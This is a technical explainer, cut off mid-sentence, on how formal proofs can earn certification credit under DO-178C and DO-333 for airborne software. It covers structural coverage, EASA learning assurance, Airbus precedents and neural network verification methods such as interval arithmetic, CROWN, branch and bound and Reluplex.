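# Certification credit for neural network proofs under DO-333, the formal methods supplement for airborne software

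## Certification credit and learning assurance in civil aviation

Civil aviation authorities, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union, certify an aircraft design before airlines may fly it. The FAA and EASA also approve the software on board, mostly by examining evidence that the developers gather as they work, such as plans, requirements, review records and test results. The usual guide to that evidence is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, completed it in 2011, and EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. A supplement from the same effort, DO-333, lets developers use mathematical proof in place of some of the reviews and tests.

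DO-178C is one permitted route to approval and has no legal force of its own. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists it as an acceptable means of compliance, provided the applicant (the company seeking approval) satisfies every objective that applies to the software.

### Levels, objectives and the chain of requirements

An objective is a result that the applicant has to show, such as "executable object code complies with high-level requirements". The number of objectives that apply depends on how much harm the software could do. According to *ML meets aerospace*, by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, safety engineers first list the ways each aircraft function could fail and grade the consequences. The worst consequence that a piece of software could contribute to then determines its design assurance level (DAL). The counts below come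 from *DO-178C Guidance*, a reference page by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage of the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
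| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C for each software level. They found that Level B adds seven objectives to those for Level C: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on whether engineers can verify the requirements and code, and one on decision coverage. This matches the totals of 62 objectives for Level C and 69 for Level B.

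Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents, each more detailed than the one before. For a landing gear warning, the system requirement might be that the aircraft warns the crew if it gets close to the ground with the gear up. Software engineers turn this into a high-level requirement that the software shall raise the warning when altitude is below 500 feet and the gear is up. Low-level requirements add enough detail (variable names, units, how often to run the check) for a programmer to write source code without further information. A compiler then turns the source code into executable object code, which the aircraft's computer runs.

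At each link, the applicant shows that the lower item complies with the upper one and traces to it, so that every requirement has code and all the code has a requirement. Engineers sometimes have to add a "derived requirement", the standard's term for one that does not come directly from the level above, and they must pass it back to the safety assessment in case it introduces a new hazard. At level D, the applicant has to account only for the high-level requirements and the object code. Level C adds low-level requirements and source code, which explains much of the increase from 26 objectives to 62.

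Applicants meet these objectives for requirements, software architecture and source code mainly through reviews, in which a qualified person reads the item against a checklist, and analyses, which are repeatable examinations such as a calculation of worst-case running time. For the executable object code, they mainly use tests. Engineers derive the test cases from the requirements, including cases with abnormal inputs, and run at least some of them on the target computer because some errors show up only there.

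### What structural coverage is for

Tests derived from requirements cannot reveal a function that no requirement mentions. Structural coverage analysis checks for such functions. Engineers run the requirements-based tests and record which parts of the code run. If a line never runs, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line does something that nobody asked for and that could happen in flight.

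The structural coverage required depends on the DAL. Suppose the warning code reads "if altitude is below 500 and the gear is up, warn". One test, at 400 feet with the gear up, executes every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires decision coverage, so the engineers need a second test in which the "if" is false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means that for each condition, a pair of tests must show that this condition alone can change the outcome. Three tests are enough here: 400 feet with the gear up (warning), 600 feet with the gear up (no warning) and 400 feet with the gear down (no warning).

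### Certification credit

Suppose the applicant runs those three tests on the target computer, the results match the high-level requirement, and the FAA accepts them as showing that the object code complies with it. The applicant has then earned certification credit, which means the FAA requires no further evidence for that objective with respect to that requirement. If the engineers had run the same tests only in a simulation on a laptop, they might have learned just as much about the code, but they would have earned no credit unless they could also show that the laptop behaves like the target computer in the ways that matter.

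Certification credit is given for a particular piece of evidence offered for a particular objective, not for a technique in general. The same reasoning applies to tools. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, under EASA's guidance, a developer who claims credit for the software environment in which a network was trained has to qualify that environment, that is, justify relying on it. A developer who claims no such credit can put the effort into checking the finished network instead.

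This scheme allows credit for evidence other than tests and reviews. DO-178C fixes the objectives, but Holloway and Graydon point out that it treats the activities for meeting them as suggestions, which an applicant may replace if the authority agrees. Showing that a replacement is good enough is difficult. In many cases, Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in the guidance or its supporting material of why a given set of objectives should suffice. An applicant who offers a new kind of evidence must therefore first work out what the old kind was for. The purpose of structural coverage is fairly clear, which makes it a useful test case for neural networks.

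### Why neural networks do not fit

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many copies of one small calculation. Each copy, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b, the neuron computes

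max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and hands the result to the neurons of the next layer. A network that recommends a cruise altitude might take in the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the wind, and give out a flight level. Nobody picks the weights by hand. In supervised learning, the kind that matters most here, developers collect many example inputs together with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights over and over to shrink the gap between the network's answers and the right ones. Then they freeze the weights. Both authorities confine their first approvals to networks that do not go on learning in service, and Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, an industry study with FAA and NASA members, had expected the same limit. A frozen network is a fixed function. Its behaviour may be hard to foresee, but there is nothing random about it.

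Traceability is the first property lost when a neural network replaces conventional code. In the gear warning, a reviewer can trace the number 500 to a specific requirement. A reviewer can't do this for a weight of 0.317 in a network's second layer, because the weight results from the whole training set and affects the output for almost every input. One could trace the network as a whole to the requirement "recommend a suitable altitude", but that link would be too coarse to help anyone find an error or an unwanted function.

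Structural coverage is even less useful for neural networks, because full coverage is still easy to achieve but no longer means much. The code that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the activation function, and all of it runs for any input. Every neuron takes part to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe. The ReLU's branch between positive and negative values hardly helps. If all neurons share the same ReLU code, one input will normally send some neurons down each branch and cover both outcomes.

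The coverage figure does not show how many ways the network can behave. Each pattern of neurons at zero and neurons above zero gives its own formula from input to output. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and each test exercises one of them. Many of the patterns can never occur, but far more can occur than anyone could test. Any of these could produce unwanted behaviour, and the coverage analysis that engineers use to look for it would show nothing missing.

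The standards bodies reached a similar view early on. In 2021, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, the engineering society behind the main guidelines for aircraft systems, published a gap analysis comparing existing standards with how developers build machine learning systems. SAE International published it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and EUROCAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported the committee's conclusion that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues made the slightly milder claim that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

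The milder wording seems better. The loop that multiplies and adds is ordinary software, and DO-178C suits it well, including the standard's rules on version control and quality assurance. The gap is in the evidence about what the weights do, and the joint committee went on to draft a new standard to fill it.

### Learning assurance

The FAA has so far worked from individual projects. An applicant proposes a use and agrees with the FAA on suitable evidence for it in a document called an issue paper. EASA started from general guidance, so much of the field's vocabulary is EASA's, including its central term, learning assurance. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that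 the resulting machine learning constituent therefore meets its requirements, generalises well enough and is robust enough. A constituent is one or more trained models plus the data processing before and after them. It generalises if it performs acceptably on inputs that were not in the training data.

The concept paper is not yet a rule, but EASA can apply it to projects case by case. According to EASA (2026), the agency proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. The proposed issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and to more autonomous systems. Under the second issue, EASA will at first accept no machine learning constituent that contains items at DAL A or B, partly because it does not yet have accepted methods for showing compliance with some of the harder objectives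 at those levels. People who work on proofs hope to supply some of these methods.

Learning assurance relies heavily on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions and input values under which the constituent is meant to work. For the cruise altitude network, the ODD would give a range for each input and the dependencies between inputs, since a heavy aircraft cannot reach every altitude that a light one can. Developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect, and later to recognise inputs in flight that fall outside it. The ODD is also useful for proofs, which need a definite set of inputs to cover. An ODD that consists of numerical ranges comes close to providing that set, but the ODD for a camera also includes conditions such as weather, which cannot be written as an interval.

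Learning assurance follows a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through verification. EASA added a second V for learning in a joint project with Daedalean, a developer of visual navigation systems. Developers work down from requirements through data management to model training, then up to verification of the trained model. Next they work down to implementation, where they convert the model for the aircraft's computer, then up through verification of the converted model, called the inference model, and its integration with the rest of the system. In practice, they repeat parts of this process many times.

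The two verification steps are separate because the trained model and the inference model differ slightly. Developers train the model on powerful machines, with software that is often unsuitable for an aircraft. The onboard computer is smaller, so converting the model may round the weights to fewer digits or change the order of the arithmetic, and either can change an output slightly. A result about the trained model applies to the inference model only if someone shows that the conversion preserved it.

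Researchers can now prove statements about some frozen neural networks that hold for every input in a region, including inputs that are never tested. Structural coverage was supposed to help provide similar assurance, but it no longer can for neural networks. Certification credit, however, requires evidence for a stated objective. The objectives in DO-178C assume a chain of requirements that a neural network breaks, and the objectives of learning assurance are new and partly unsettled. This raises the question of whether a proof about such a network can earn credit, and for which objectives.

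## What DO-333 accepts as a formal proof

DO-333 settles in advance much of the argument that an applicant would otherwise have to make for accepting mathematical proof as a new kind of evidence. DO-178B, the 1992 version of the standard, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative, so companies that wanted credit for proofs had to negotiate it with the authorities.

Brown, Delseny and colleagues explained the conditions for accepting a formal proof in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), while their committee was still drafting the supplement. Moy and Ledinot's *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) described the final text, which largely keeps the draft's definitions and its substitute for structural coverage.

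### A formal analysis of a formal model

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. A model is an abstract representation of some aspects of the software. It is formal if its notation has an unambiguous, mathematically defined syntax (which expressions are allowed) and semantics (what each one means). A whiteboard sketch of boxes and arrows is not a formal model, because two engineers can read the same arrow differently. Program code can be one, and according to Brown and colleagues, so can object code, provided the analysis gives it the same meaning as the target hardware does.

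The analysis has to be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it may not. A sound tool may still fail to prove a true property or warn of a fault that cannot occur. These errors waste engineers' time but do not give them false confidence. A tool that only searches for likely bugs does not qualify, because a program with no reported bugs may still have some. The applicant has to justify the soundness of each method used.

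The applicant also has to describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. Suppose engineers prove that an altitude calculation never overflows, assuming the sensor reports values between −1,000 and 60,000 feet. If a faulty sensor sends 70,000, the proof no longer applies. They could justify the assumption by adding a check that rejects out-of-range values before the calculation.

DO-333 sorts the analyses that can meet these conditions into three families.

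Theorem proving, also called deductive verification, derives the property from the model using rules of logic, usually with a program that handles the routine steps. Finding a proof can be hard or even impossible, but Brown and colleagues note that checking a finished one automatically is usually trivial.

Model checking explores all possible behaviours of the model. If the property fails, the checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the failure. However, a large enough model exceeds the capacity of any checker, and a model with only 30 on/off variables can have about a billion states.

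Abstract interpretation runs the program on approximations, such as ranges, instead of exact values. The approximation always includes everything the real program can do, which makes the method sound, but it may include more. If x lies between 0 and 10, simple range arithmetic puts x − x between −10 and 10, although it is always 0. The tool would then warn that 1/(x − x + 5) might divide by zero, which is a false alarm. More precise approximations produce fewer false alarms. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues reported in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009) that Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool, could analyse programs of 500,000 lines with almost no false alarms, but only after its developers had specialised it for one family of control programs.

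### Translating the requirement

Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language, but a proof needs a formula. DO-333 therefore requires the applicant to show, by review or analysis, that the formula is a conservative representation of the original requirement. This means any software that satisfies the formula must also satisfy the requirement.

For the landing gear warning, an engineer might write the formula as "for every altitude from 0 to 500 feet with the gear up, the warning is on". This leaves out negative altitudes, which an altimeter can show at an airport below sea level. Software that left the warning off at −10 feet would violate the requirement but still satisfy the formula. A theorem prover would not detect the error, because it checks the software only against the formula.

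Brown and colleagues warn that conservatism may be difficult to establish if the sentence and the formula differ too much in meaning. They differ little for an altitude threshold, but much more for a requirement such as "recognise the runway".

### What a proof may replace

DO-333 follows the layout of DO-178C, whose annex lists the objectives in numbered tables, one for each stage of the work. In *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains where the supplement adds objectives. It adds objectives on the use of the formal method to each of Tables FM.A-3 to FM.A-5. It adds none to Table FM.A-6, which covers object code, but if the applicant verifies object code formally, objective FM-10 in Table FM.A-7 applies instead.

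| DO-333 table | What the applicant verifies | Usual evidence | What formal analysis can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FM.A-3 | High-level requirements | Reviews and analyses | Replace many of them |
| FM.A-4 | Low-level requirements and software architecture | Reviews and analyses | Replace many of them |
| FM.A-5 | Source code | Reviews and analyses | Replace many of them |
| FM.A-6 | Executable object code | Tests | Replace some of them |
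| FM.A-7 | The verification itself | Coverage analysis | Meet substitute conditions for structural coverage |

DO-333 changes little for requirements, architecture and source code, because DO-178C already accepts analyses of them and a formal analysis is one more kind. If a high-level requirement and the low-level requirements beneath it are all formal, a proof can show that the low-level requirements satisfy the high-level one. A tool can also check a set of formal requirements for contradictions. Formal analysis can support traceability by showing that each lower item is necessary to satisfy some item above it.

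For some requirements, a proof is better evidence than tests could be. For example, a proof may verify that something never happens, which no finite set of tests can do in general. A person still has to review whether a derived requirement has a good reason to exist, because a proof cannot show that.

The drafters found object code difficult because DO-178B envisaged only tests as evidence for it. The draft allowed proof to replace tests for some properties, such as worst-case running time and memory use, and allowed formal verification of object code against high-level or low-level requirements. Testing was still mandatory, and Brown and colleagues expected it to remain the primary means of verifying object code.

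Souyris and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory Onera gave two reasons for keeping tests, and both would apply even with a perfect proof about the software. Engineers have to run the real program on the real computer to check that software and hardware work together. These tests also uncover defects in the hardware, which manufacturers often develop almost from scratch for a new aircraft.

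DO-333 allows an applicant to formalise a few requirements and handle the rest under DO-178C. An applicant who writes formal requirements just to catch mistakes early, and plans no formal analysis for verification, does not have to comply with DO-333.

### From a requirement to an objective

In 2012, NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to help applicants and authorities use the supplement. The main result was *DO-333 Case Studies*, a report by Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins, published by NASA. They applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system, which computes the steering commands that bring an aircraft onto its intended path. They focused on the evidence that could satisfy DO-178C's verification objectives. NASA describes the studies as illustrations and not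 as a complete certification effort, so they show how an applicant could argue for credit but are not an example of an authority granting it.

A toy system of the same kind makes the route from requirement to objective easier to follow. Suppose it has a left and a right channel, and a high-level requirement that exactly one channel shall be in command at all times. The low-level requirements give each channel a flag, L or R, that is true when the channel is in command. At the start, L is true and R is false. Both channels flip their flags when the pilot presses a transfer button, and otherwise leave them unchanged.

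The formal version of the high-level requirement is

L ≠ R in every state that the system can reach.

A theorem prover can establish this by induction. The flags differ at the start. If they differ before a step and the pilot presses the button, both flip and they still differ. If the pilot does not press it, neither changes. They therefore differ after any number of steps. A model checker would get the same answer by listing states. It would find that the system can reach only two of the four combinations of L and R, and that the flags differ in both.

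For this one requirement, the applicant could offer the proof toward the objective in Table FM.A-4 that low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements. The authority would also expect a justification of the method and a review of the formula. The reviewer might ask, for instance, whether "at all times" includes the middle of a step, when one flag has flipped and the other has not.

The proof also depends on the easily missed assumption that both channels receive each press in the same step. If the right channel receives a press one step late, the left channel gives up command before the right one takes it, and neither is in command for one step. A model checker would report this sequence if the model allowed the delay. The engineers would then have to change the design or show that the hardware always delivers the press to both channels together.

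Even a fully justified proof of the design would earn no certification credit for the code. The applicant would need a further proof or review for the source code under Table FM.A-5 and evidence for the object code under Table FM.A-6.

### From source code to object code

Proving what a program computes is usually feasible only on its source code, and a compiler error could make the proved property false for the object code. Tests on the target computer guard against this without extra effort because they run the compiler's output. An applicant who replaces these tests with proofs about source code therefore has an additional objective, property preservation, which requires showing that the properties proved for the source code also hold for the object code.

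Applicants can do this by tracing the object code back to the source. Moy and Ledinot mention several aids, including coding rules that ban hard-to-trace language features, compiler settings that preserve the order of operations, and traceability analyses from the compiler's supplier. Applicants could instead qualify the compiler, but they rarely do because of the effort.

Souyris and colleagues described two techniques that Airbus was considering in 2009 for proving that a compiler's output means the same as its input. A certified compiler comes with a single proof that covers every compilation. A translation validator is separate from the compiler and proves the equivalence after each compilation.

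Military Embedded Systems describes a cheaper approach for SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. Programmers give each function a contract that states what must be true of its inputs (the precondition) and its results (the postcondition). Engineers prove the contracts on the source code, then run the integration tests with the contracts compiled in as checks. If the compiler had broken a proved property, a check would very probably fail. They then rerun the tests without the checks to confirm that the outputs match. Passing these tests gives high confidence in the compiler's output but does not prove it correct.

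### What stands in for structural coverage

A proof does not run the code, so structural coverage cannot show whether enough has been proved. The drafters therefore replaced the coverage measurement with four conditions that serve the same purpose. According to Military Embedded Systems, the objectives that apply when proof replaces unit tests are numbers 5 to 8 of Table FM.A-7.

**Complete coverage of each requirement.** A proof of a requirement covers every case within its assumptions, whereas a test checks only one case. The assumptions must still be verified. In the toy system, the proof covers every possible series of button presses, but only if both channels receive them together.

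**Completeness of the set of requirements.** The applicant has to show that the requirements specify the output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. Suppose the toy system's requirements covered only the case in which the pilot presses the button. Code that also swapped command at random would satisfy them. Engineers can detect such gaps by checking that the cases cover every input without overlapping, and that each case mentions every output. A manual review completes the check.

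Both the tool and the review can miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. The toy requirements are complete in DO-333's sense but do not specify what should happen if one channel fails. Under the draft, an applicant who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage analysis, which would help little with a neural network.

The applicant has to show that the code has **no unintended data flow**, meaning that each output depends only on the inputs the requirements name. In the toy system, the new value of a flag should depend only on its old value and the button. If the code also reads the airspeed, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. Tools can trace these dependencies automatically and compare them with the design.

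**Identification of dead and deactivated code.** Dead code is present by mistake and can never run. Deactivated code is there on purpose but is not meant to run in this particular aircraft. DO-333 requires the applicant to look for extraneous code by review or non-formal analysis because, as Moy and Ledinot explain, no tool can decide for every program whether a given line can ever run. A tool will either miss some lines that cannot run, which makes it unsound, or flag too many lines that can run to be useful.

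The manual search is less of a burden if the applicant has met the other three conditions, because reviewers then only need to look for code that cannot run. Coverage analysis during testing finds both such code and unwanted functions that could run but that no test has triggered. The unwanted functions are more dangerous, but the conditions on requirements and data flow already guard against them. This argument depends heavily on the requirements being complete, because a proof cannot rule out behaviour that they leave open.

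### Precedents at Airbus and Dassault

Airbus earned certification credit for proofs before DO-333 existed. Moy and Ledinot report that a technique called unit proof replaced some testing of critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. The account comes from the companies themselves, since Ledinot worked at Dassault-Aviation and one co-author at Airbus, but it is specific about what the proofs replaced.

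Unit proof takes its name from unit testing, in which engineers test each small function of a program separately. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements of each function as preconditions, postconditions and permitted data flows. After writing the function in C, the engineer gives the code and the requirements to Caveat, a theorem prover that Airbus has used for this since 2002. Caveat extracts the data flows for comparison with the design, then tries to prove that the code meets its requirements, though some proofs need an engineer's guidance.

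The proofs counted towards the objective that executable code complies with low-level requirements. They replaced unit tests for both normal and abnormal inputs, except tests for run-time errors such as numeric overflow. Airbus continued to test compliance with high-level requirements, which it wrote in ordinary language. It also analysed the compiler's output to make sure that the proved properties still held.

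DO-178B did not provide for this, so Airbus had to agree it with the authorities as an alternative method of compliance. According to Souyris and colleagues, coverage was the most complex issue for certification. Airbus argued that its set of properties was complete, and supported this with formal proof and reviews. Caveat checked that each function's contract specified a behaviour for all possible inputs, engineers confirmed by hand that the contract determined the value of every output, and a separate review looked for unreachable code. This argument fits the conditions that DO-333 later adopted.

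Airbus also had to qualify Caveat as a verification tool. Under DO-178B, this meant running it on a set of representative cases and checking that it gave the expected results. Airbus qualified two abstract interpretation tools in the same way: aiT, which computes an upper limit on running time, and Stackanalyzer, which computes one for memory use. Both analyse object code directly, so the compiler cannot invalidate their results. Souyris and colleagues state that Airbus derived certification credit from every formal technique it had introduced by then. However, Moy and Ledinot do not count the work on running time and memory as a replacement for testing, which leaves unit proof as the clearest precedent.

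The evidence from Dassault-Aviation is a weaker precedent for credit because the company used proofs experimentally. Since 2004, a group there had applied them to flight control software for Falcon business jets, to show that abnormal inputs could not break the software's internal assumptions. The proofs covered a few hundred properties, most of them limits on the range of a value. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the properties, and theorem provers handled the rest. The group aimed to replace robustness tests at the integration stage, but Dassault had found such tests costly and inconclusive and had relied on manual analysis, so in practice the proofs mechanised that analysis.

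Both companies found that proofs saved effort mainly when engineers repeated them. At Dassault, setting up the analysis took about a person-month, roughly as long as doing the work by hand for one release. Engineers could then rerun it for later releases and save about a person-month each time. Airbus reported that proofs took less effort overall than unit testing, in particular because they made maintenance easier.

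Suppliers now present proof as a standard route to certification. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* includes a use case in which SPARK contracts serve as the low-level requirements and the applicant claims credit under DO-333 for reduced testing. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, and the use case describes a possible process, not a particular approved aircraft.

Unit proof worked at Airbus because engineers had already divided the software into small functions and could specify the outputs of each one exactly. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective industrial technique for proving a whole avionics program in C correct against its requirements.

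## What robustness and reachability proofs establish about a neural network

The neurons in a trained network have no contracts like those that Airbus wrote for its functions, so verification tools treat the network as one large function N and try to prove statements of the form

for every input x in a set X, the output N(x) lies in a set Y.

Engineers choose the sets X and Y. For the cruise altitude network, X might contain every permitted combination of weight, temperature and wind, and Y every flight level below the aircraft's ceiling. Many tools also search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. If a tool shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in X.

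### Robustness, reachability and closed loops

For local robustness, X is a small region around one input x₀. With a radius ε and an output tolerance δ, the property is

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i, then |N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ δ.

For a network that sorts its inputs into classes, the usual version requires the top-scoring class to stay the same. Neither version requires the output to be correct. A network that recommends a dangerously high altitude at x₀, and nearly the same altitude throughout the surrounding region, is still robust. To bound the network's error across the region, engineers also need to know that its error at x₀ is at most e and that the correct answer varies by at most c from its value at x₀. If the network's output varies by at most δ from its value at x₀, the error anywhere in the region is at most δ + e + c.

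Output reachability needs no reference point. X can be any region, up to the whole ODD, and the tool computes a set R that contains every possible output:

R ⊇ { N(x) : x in X }.

If R lies inside Y, the tool has proved the property. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) studies a version in which linear inequalities describe both sets. These inequalities can express a range for each input, or a rule that the permitted temperature range shrinks as weight increases.

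In a closed loop, the network's output changes its next input. If s is the state of the aircraft and f is a model of how it moves, then

s(t+1) = f( s(t), N(s(t)) ).

A reachability tool takes a set of starting states and computes a set that contains every state possible one step later, then another for the step after that, and checks that none of these sets includes an unsafe state. If a set includes states that can't actually occur, the error carries over into the next set. Suppose d is an aircraft's distance in metres from the centreline of a taxiway, and the network outputs a correction of exactly d/2. An aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the centreline is within 0.5 metres after one step. A tool that keeps only the range of the correction, −0.5 to 0.5, has to allow for corrections in the wrong direction, so its bound is 1.5 metres. After ten steps its bound is about 58 metres, although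 the aircraft is within about a millimetre of the centreline.

A proof that covers ten steps does not cover the eleventh. To cover unlimited time, engineers look for a set of safe states that includes all the starting states and that the system can never leave. They only need to check that one step from any state in the set leads to another state in the set, so an ordinary output reachability tool can do it if they build f into the network. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, includes test problems of this kind with two to six state variables (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The proof applies to the real system only as far as f is accurate. In another set of problems, about a small quadrotor, f is a neural network that approximates the real dynamics, so the proofs are about the approximation.

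### A network with two neurons

The following network is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Let x₁ lie in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1], and let the requirement be |y| ≤ 0.3. The output is 0 at the centre of this region, (1, 0), so the requirement is local robustness with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. To get the lower end of a weighted sum, it uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The upper end works the other way round. This puts x₁ − x₂ in [0.9 − 0.1, 1.1 + 0.1], which is [0.8, 1.2], and x₁ + x₂ in the same range. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them alone, and

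y lies in [0.8 − 1.2, 1.2 − 0.8] = [−0.4, 0.4].

This range is too wide to prove the requirement. For y to reach −0.4, h₁ would have to be 0.8 while h₂ is 1.2, but h₁ = 0.8 requires x₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 1.2 requires x₁ = 1.1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons sharing the same x₁, just as it doesn't account for x − x always being 0.

A method that keeps the formulas does better. Since neither ReLU changes anything here,

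y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂,

so y lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and the requirement holds.

Both methods are sound, because the range they compute always contains every output the network can produce. Interval arithmetic is not complete, so it cannot always prove or disprove a property, even with unlimited time. It would return the same [−0.4, 0.4] for the requirement |y| ≤ 0.15, which is false (x₂ = 0.1 gives y = −0.2), so an inconclusive result does not show whether the property holds. DO-333 does not require completeness, so an applicant may use an incomplete tool but will get no credit for the properties the tool fails to prove.

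Some tools can return a positive verdict for a property that does not hold. SobolBox, one of the competition entries, estimates the range of a network's outputs by running the network on well-spread sample points and then searching for extremes. The estimate can be narrower than the true range but never wider, so it can miss outputs that violate the property. SobolBox's developer describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

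### Enclosing a ReLU between straight lines

The example was easy because neither ReLU could switch between its two branches. If x₁ instead ranges over [−0.9, 0.9], both sums run from −1 to 1, so either neuron may be active (passing its sum on) or inactive (outputting zero). The true range of y is still [−0.2, 0.2], because the two sums never differ by more than 0.2 and applying ReLU to two numbers never increases the difference between them. Interval arithmetic, however, gives the wider range [−1, 1].

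Linear relaxation, the basis of a family of methods called CROWN, replaces each undecided ReLU with a pair of straight lines that enclose it. If the neuron's sum z runs from a negative l to a positive u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. Here l = −1 and u = 1. With α = ½, each ReLU lies between z/2 and (z + 1)/2. The largest possible y combines the upper line for h₁ with the lower line for h₂:

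y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = ½ − x₂ ≤ 0.6.

By symmetry, y is at least −0.6. The range is tighter than [−1, 1] because the shared x₁ cancels again, but it is still too wide to prove |y| ≤ 0.3.

With a slope of α = 0, the upper bound would have been 1, no better than interval arithmetic. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps that tighten the bounds. In this example ½ is already the best slope, so the remaining looseness comes from using straight lines as bounds.

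### Splitting into cases

A tool can replace a ReLU with its input if it assumes the ReLU is active, or with zero if it assumes the ReLU is inactive. Once it has done this for every neuron, the network is a linear formula and the tool can compute its exact range. It has to repeat this for every pattern of active and inactive neurons, up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons.

Branch and bound avoids most of these cases. The tool splits on one neuron, computes bounds for each half, and splits again only where the bounds are still too loose. In the example:

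- If h₁ is inactive, then x₁ ≤ x₂, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.2. That puts y in [−0.2, 0], which proves the requirement without splitting on h₂.
- If h₁ is active, the lines around h₂ put y between about −0.33 and 0.2. This narrowly misses, so the tool splits on h₂.
  - With h₂ active, y = −2x₂, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2].
  - With h₂ inactive, y = x₁ − x₂ and x₁ ≤ −x₂, so y lies in [0, 0.2].

The tool proved the requirement with three final cases instead of four because it used the assumption about h₁ to tighten the bounds on h₂. The β-CROWN method does this efficiently in large networks, and the combined tool, α,β-CROWN, runs many cases at once on a graphics processor.

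An earlier tool, Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It looks for a counterexample by assigning a value to every neuron and repairing the values that break a rule. A ReLU can be temporarily wrong, and Reluplex splits it into cases only after repairing it five times. The tool also tightens bounds as it searches, much as interval arithmetic does. Katz and colleagues often found that once they had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others. Some of the same researchers later built a successor, Marabou.

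Tools can also split the inputs. In the original example, interval arithmetic succeeds if the range of x₁ is cut in half, because each half gives y in [−0.3, 0.3]. Small enough pieces would prove any tolerance above 0.2. The bound |y| ≤ 0.2 also holds, but no finite number of pieces would prove it, whereas splitting on the ReLUs proves it at once. Input splitting works well with five inputs but badly with thousands, since halving each of n inputs once produces 2ⁿ pieces. PyRAT, a French tool based on abstract interpretation, splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones.

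### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

No known method avoids the explosion of cases for every network. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly (in polynomial time), and that a quick method for finding one would also give quick methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

The argument that it is this hard goes through 3SAT, a standard puzzle about true-or-false variables. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to satisfy them all at once. One can build a network whose inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with three terms a, b and c, it computes

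1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the inputs solve the puzzle. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network can reach that total could therefore quickly solve 3SAT.

One gap remains, because a network's inputs can also be fractions. Katz and colleagues added a small component to rule these out, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it let every value between 0 and 1 through. They replaced it with

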